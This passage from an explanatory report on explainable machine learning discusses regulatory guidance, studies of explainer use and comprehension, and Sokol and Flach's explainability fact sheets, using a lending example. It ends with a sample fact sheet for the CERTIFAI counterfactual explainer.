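| Fairness | Steps to prevent bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | Approval rates for each group | Partly, if someone runs it on many people |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability and security | How often approved borrowers default | No |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | What refusals do to poorer areas | No |

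LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches mainly provide the first type of explanation. They can help a little with data and fairness, but the rest has to come from records, tests and the people in charge. The guidance is probably the clearest official statement that organisations need several types of explanation, but it rests on legal and practical judgement and does not establish that people benefit from receiving all six.

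The ICO published the final version of its guidance in 2020. The guidance has never been a statutory code, so an organisation does not break the law just by departing from it. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions. The Act makes it easier for organisations to rely on such decisions but keeps safeguards that let people obtain information, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

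### What organisations do

The best-known study of practice, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), suggests that explanations seldom reached the people these laws protect. It is based on interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Most explainers in use served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models. Some organisations also showed explanations to staff such as loan officers and content moderators. The most common explanations were feature attributions, often calculated with Shapley values.

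Organisations mostly used explainers for what this report calls diagnosis. Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping the explanations in-house. Judging whether an explanation made sense often took an expert, and some methods were too slow to use while a customer waited. Attributions also describe correlations that outsiders might mistake for causes. For example, an applicant who sees that a model favours people with three credit cards might open two more and damage their chances. Engineers can investigate such a correlation before anyone acts on it.

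These reasons fit the evidence from experiments and theory, but the organisations in the study were not a random sample, and interviewees may have described their work as more orderly than it was. The interviews are also more than six years old. They predate the AI Act and most companies' use of large language models, so the balance between engineers and customers may have changed.

Another obstacle is that many organisations do not fully understand the models they use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024) surveyed banks, insurers and other financial firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*. Of the firms using AI, 34 percent said they understood it completely and 46 percent said they understood it partially, often because another company had supplied the model. Feature importance and Shapley values were again the most popular explanation methods.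 A firm can run SHAP on a model it bought and still be unable to tell a regulator why the supplier included a postcode or what data the supplier used. Article 13 is meant to reduce this problem. The survey relied on firms' own reports, so some firms that claimed complete understanding may be mistaken.

Users and developers describe different needs when researchers interview them. For *"Help Me Help the AI"*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Many wanted explanations that would help them use the app better, for instance by showing them how to take a clearer photo or when to doubt an identification. They cared less about technical details of the model, so a developer's list of attributions would not have met their needs. Misidentifying a bird does little harm, so refused borrowers and patients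 may well have other priorities.

Regulators could narrow the gap between sending an explanation and helping the person who receives it by asking organisations for evidence that the explanation worked. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-week exercise in which researchers with backgrounds in AI and policy drafted a rule on explanations, tried to comply with it or get around it, and revised it after discussing the results each week. The researchers found that they had to decide what would count as evidence of compliance while still writing the rule, and they came to regard studies with human participants as an important form of that evidence, though the exercise was small and involved no real companies or penalties. Regulation B requires our lender to send accurate reasons on time. A rule like the researchers'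 might also require it to show that most applicants who read "area of residence" understood what had counted against them.

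## Whether an explainer should state its purposes and limits

A lender that had to show that its explanations worked would need to know what its explainer was designed for and how anyone had tested it. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that every explainer come with this information in a standard form. Their fact sheet has 36 items under five headings:

| Heading | Items | Examples |
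|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Which models it works with; whether it explains one prediction or the whole model |
| Operational | 10 | Intended audience and applications; whether the explanations are causal |
| Usability | 11 | How closely an explanation matches the model; whether the reader can act on it |
| Safety | 4 | What it gives away about the model; whether a second run gives the same result |
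| Validation | 2 | Tests with people; tests on a computer |

A sheet stating an explainer's purposes and limits is meant to give developers a checklist, help engineers choose an explainer, and help regulators compare several. It has been likened to the nutrition label on food, because readers who know the layout can go straight to the entry they need.

### Purpose, audience and misuse

Developers list an explainer's intended applications under item O7. Sokol and Flach observe that most explainers are designed for transparency, but that some can also help people debug a model, which they count as accountability, or show that it is fair. They want the entry to give the "envisaged (and validated) deployment context", because people could do unintended harm by using an explainer in the wrong setting. Validation matters because a developer could list "fairness" when an explainer's output sometimes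 includes race, without showing that anyone can use it to find discrimination.

Even a validated list can be too vague. Sokol and Flach give disparate treatment as an example of a fairness use, which counterfactuals can reveal. Sokol's slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, apply the items to a counterfactual explainer but give disparate impact as the example instead. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and a counterfactual that changes only the person's race can expose it. But no applicant's counterfactual would reveal the disparate impact of our lender's postcode rule, because ethnicity isn't an input. The entry should therefore state which question about fairness the explainer can be used to answer. The entry on accountability should be equally specific, since Sokol and Flach mention only diagnosis, and an explainer that helps developers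 find faults may be no use to an ombudsman.

Several other items depend on the purpose. Under O6, developers describe the audience, including what kind of knowledge it has. A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and an engineer who understands the model may know nothing about medicine.

Item O8 concerns causality. "Earn 8 more" is true of the lender's model, but it doesn't follow that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. Sokol and Flach want developers to tell users when explanations are not causal, because people are tempted to read them as causal. An explanation can also be accurate but impossible to act on. In one of Sokol's examples, an applicant learns that being ten years younger would have secured the loan.

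Under the safety items, developers consider how many explanations someone would need to copy or game the model. For our lender, two are enough. An applicant who earns 42 thousand outside the favoured postcode learns that they needed 8 thousand more, so the threshold there is 50 thousand. Another who earns 36 thousand inside it learns that they needed 4 thousand more, so the threshold there is 40 thousand. By comparing letters, they can work out that the postcode is worth 10 thousand of income, and the next applicant may give a friend's address.

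An auditor needs this information, so Sokol and Flach expect a certification tool to reveal more than one that gives explanations to customers. To protect a model, they suggest blurring its thresholds, for instance by telling people that they need "slightly more". That would spoil the advice, because an applicant who needs 2 more and one who needs 8 more could get the same letter.

The last two items cover validation, which should take place in a setting like the one where the explainer will be used. A lender could test recourse by letting refused applicants reapply, by asking online workers to judge invented applications, or by having a computer measure how far applications are from approval. The second and third tests are cheaper but less like the real task, so a sheet should record which kind of test supports each purpose.

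### The sheet for LIME

The one completed sheet that Sokol and Flach published with their paper is for LIME, which other researchers invented. They say its main function is to make a prediction more transparent and that someone with enough background knowledge can also use it to debug a model, but they do not list fairness as one of its uses.

Their entries include some serious limits. LIME's explanations hold only for the data point they describe, and they can change from one run to the next because LIME generates its altered copies at random. Sokol and Flach suggest fixing the random seed, a number that determines which copies the program generates. This makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate, since another seed could give a different one. Running LIME with many seeds and reporting how much the weights vary would be more informative.

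LIME also does not tell people how much to change a feature. Its standard software sorts numbers into bands before it fits the weights, unless the user turns this off. The weights we gave for our lender, 1 point per thousand of income and 10 points for the postcode, were fitted without bands. Suppose the software instead uses four income bands (in thousands), 25–35, 35–45, 45–55 and 55–65, with equal numbers of people spread evenly within each. Incomes in the second band average 40 and those in the other three average about 47, so the weight for "income between 35 and 45" is about −7. Outside the favoured postcode, an applicant who earns 36 needs 14 more and one who earns 44 needs 6 more, but both see the same weight of −7.

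Here the software lacks a property that the method has in theory, which Sokol and Flach say is a common problem. They recommend stating whether each entry describes the method, the software or both. Their own entry on leaks could have used this distinction. They write there that LIME's weights leak no information, although the choice of bands may reveal something about the data. But without the bands, LIME's weights for our lender are the entire rule except the threshold.

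The sheet lists three user studies by LIME's inventors under validation. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that labeled text as being about Christianity or atheism. One had learned quirks of its newsgroup collection, and the other was trained without many of the misleading words. The flawed classifier was more accurate on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on a new set of web pages (57.3 percent against 69.0). Workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side usually chose the one that did better on the new pages.

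In the second study, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the flawed classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took a worker about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the new web pages.

The third study used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly, so that it told wolves from huskies by whether the photo contained snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

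All three mainly test diagnosis, although the sheet gives transparency as LIME's main function. No participant had to find a way to get a better decision or judge whether a model disadvantaged a group. The husky result may not extend to discrimination, even though a model can wrongly rely on a postcode much as it can on snow. Everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf, whereas participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment apparently needed the researchers to tell them that university could stand in for gender.

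On this evidence, debugging should be listed as a validated use of LIME. For fairness, LIME can point to possible problems, which someone then has to check by other means. Recourse should be listed as a use LIME is not meant for.

### What people read into explanations

The case for stating limits is strong if people don't notice them on their own. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 British online workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. The correct answer for the open statement was that they could not tell.

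On statements that the explanations settled, participants did best with a chart of how two features affected the prediction (85 percent correct), followed by a chart of each feature's overall importance (68 percent), counterfactuals (53 percent) and a display of the whole model (50 percent). On statements that the explanations left open, participants did worse with every kind of explanation, and the highest score was 39 percent, with counterfactuals. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

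Many people assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Someone told to "earn 8 more" might likewise conclude that the lender cares mainly about income, and never ask about the postcode. Some people shown the importance chart drew wrong conclusions about whether a feature had raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk, and they were more confident than those who didn't make this mistake.

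People over-interpreted the importance chart even though a note said it showed how important each measurement was "overall", so a plain statement of scope was not enough. The experiment did not test a note that spelled out what the chart left open. Xuan and colleagues, who include Sokol, doubt that such a note would be enough, because every explanation leaves too many things open to list and people may not know how to apply the warnings they read. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as feature importance and a counterfactual. That could backfire, since feature importance was one of the two kinds people over-interpreted most.

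### Whether warnings change behaviour

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested statements of purpose and warnings separately. In a university database course, 199 students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answers with an AI tutor built on GPT-4. Some students first read about the tutor's goals and restrictions, either in full or in summary, while others read an unrelated text. For some students in each group, the tutor ended its responses with a reminder to check them.

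The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, which made it a good test of overreliance. After consulting it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw reminders lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for those who saw none, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The instruction that produced the reminders may also have changed the tutor's advice, so the reminders might not explain the whole difference.

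Statements of purpose did not improve marks. Students who read the full version gained less confidence than those who read the unrelated text, which was desirable here, and they pasted the question straight into the tutor less often. But students who read a statement also expected the tutor to be more helpful, and their ratings fell by 1.28 points after they used it, compared with 0.83 for the others. Some also tried to make the tutor break the restrictions they had just read about. This evidence is indirect because a tutor is not an explainer, but it favours placing a specific warning next to the output over describing the tool in advance.

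An alternative to a written warning is to show people a conflicting prediction from another model, with its own explanation. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports that this reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy in an experiment on spotting deceptive reviews. The second explanation gives people something to weigh against the first, whereas a warning only gives them a reason to doubt it. This approach would suit a loan officer better than a refused applicant, who needs to know about the model that made the decision.

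*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) proposes warning labels that include an explanation's "non-goals". For example, a label on a description of a model's training data could state that the description helps people assess the data's coverage but not verify that an individual prediction is correct or fair. Anik and Bunt have not tested such labels. In their study of 32 people, detailed descriptions of training data increased trust and the feeling of understanding more than summaries did. They could not establish that people understood more, and they noticed that participants read the details selectively. A 36-item sheet might reassure people in the same way, so applicants would probably be better off with the one or two limits that matter to them.

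### Who would fill in the sheets

Developers have a reason to describe their own explainers too favorably. Sokol and Flach reply that outsiders need only be familiar with an explainer to write or correct its sheet, and their LIME sheet is an example. They also propose hosting sheets on a public website where others can review them. This could work well for open-source explainers, but it helps less with a lender's own version, because outsiders cannot see settings such as SHAP's reference group.

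Sokol and Flach acknowledge that a complete sheet takes a lot of work, but point out that people can share the work and do it gradually. They also believe that a list like theirs could have helped to avoid problems such as LIME's instability, which other researchers discovered after its release. This is plausible, since the item on stability would have prompted someone to run LIME twice, but a single example chosen with hindsight is weak evidence.

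Sheets also go out of date, which is why Sokol and Flach recommend numbered versions. In one of their own entries, they wrote that nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations, which includes whether they agree across models. That entry now needs revising because *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* has since compared LIME's explanations across 27 models of wine quality.

All of these replies depend on people writing and maintaining the sheets. Sokol and Flach planned a second sheet, for Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method, but Sokol's slides show only the one for LIME. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach also use the list of items to organise their discussion of which parts of a system need explaining and to whom.

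Model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, give a better idea of what to expect. Many are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses about 32,000 cards and finds that developers fill in the limitations section less often than other sections. Those who do fill it in tend to write at length, averaging 161 words among the top 1,000 cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) finds that more than 90 percent of a sample of 100 cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation, about 60 percent listed out-of-scope uses, and only about 20 percent covered interpretability. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely discussed them in depth.

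Datasets seem to be better documented than models. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) reports that developers on the same website fill in 14 of the 17 recommended subsections more than half the time. A template can evidently get people to write something, but when they document models, they are most likely to neglect the parts that an explainer's users would need most. A regulator that wanted fact sheets could require a few entries, such as purposes, tests, settings and known failures, and leave the rest optional.

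### When a stated purpose becomes a shield

A sheet can also protect an organisation from the people its decisions affect. Suppose our lender publishes one stating, truthfully, that its explainer helps customers understand decisions and is unsuitable for assessing fairness. If an applicant receives "postcode: −5" and complains of discrimination, the lender may reply that the explainer was never meant to show that. But the stated limit means only that the −5 does not prove discrimination. The applicant still has good reason to ask where the ten points came from, and the lender's duty to answer does not depend on the explainer's purpose.

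Conversely, the lender could cite an explainer "designed for fairness" as evidence that it treats people fairly. Sokol and Flach ask for validated uses, so the lender would at least have to produce a test. That requirement doesn't help when the lender truthfully states that its explainer can't be used to assess fairness. A better safeguard would be to require every such statement to name a method that can answer the excluded question, such as comparing approval rates, and a person who has to respond to complaints.

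Warnings can also shift responsibility. One student in the experiment by Bo and colleagues wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's fault. A lender that prints "this explanation may be inaccurate" on every refusal instead makes the applicant responsible for checking an explanation of a model they cannot query.

Stated limits are more useful when they are specific enough to check. Caraker and colleagues offer a template for disclosing that a model's feature rankings change when it is retrained. They argue that this instability is a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose in their instructions. This is debatable because a change in ranking does not necessarily put anyone at risk.

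To find unstable pairs of features, they train M models and calculate

Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M).

They treat a pair of features as unstable if Z is below 1.96. This tests whether the average ranking is reliable, which is a much weaker requirement than a reliable ranking from each model. With 25 models, a pair passes if the average difference exceeds 1.96/5, or about 0.39 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 35 percent of individual models would still reverse the order of a pair that only just passed. A lender using one model could therefore have nothing to disclose under this test, even though about one retraining in three would reverse the order. A count would be clearer, such as "income ranked above debt-to-income ratio in 16 of 25 retrained models."

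### A sample sheet

Here is a short sheet for CERTIFAI, the counterfactual explainer by Sharma and colleagues, as an outsider might write it from published tests. Some entries apply to every purpose:

- The reported distance is an upper limit.
- The search involves random choices. Users should run it several times and report how much the results vary.
- A counterfactual describes one version of a model and may stop working after retraining.
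- A counterfactual is not evidence about what causes people to repay loans or fall ill.

The remaining entries depend on the purpose:

| Purpose | Settings | Evidence | Conclusions it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: understanding a refusal | One applicant; several varied counterfactuals | No tests of CERTIFAI with people. With other counterfactuals, Xuan and colleagues found that 53 percent of participants understood what was stated | The features named are the most important, or the others don't matter |
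| Transparency: recourse | Only features the applicant can change; distance reflects effort | A few worked examples, some of them unrealistic; no applicants reapplied | The change is affordable, or will still work next year |
| Fairness to one person | Two runs that differ only in whether the protected attribute can change | Shorter distances for two of the three people reported | The model is fair if the distance stays the same, or uses no proxies |
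| Fairness between groups | The same settings for everyone; refused applicants only; approval rates reported alongside | Burden differed by race in one income dataset; no comparison with an independent measure | Equal burden means equal treatment, or unequal burden is unlawful |
| Accountability: diagnosis | All inputs; any feature an attacker could alter | Ranked three image networks in the same order as CLEVER | The model is accurate, or has no other faults |
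| Accountability: answerability | An outside examiner chooses the settings and can query the model | None | The decision was justified; for that, ask the lender for its reasons and records |
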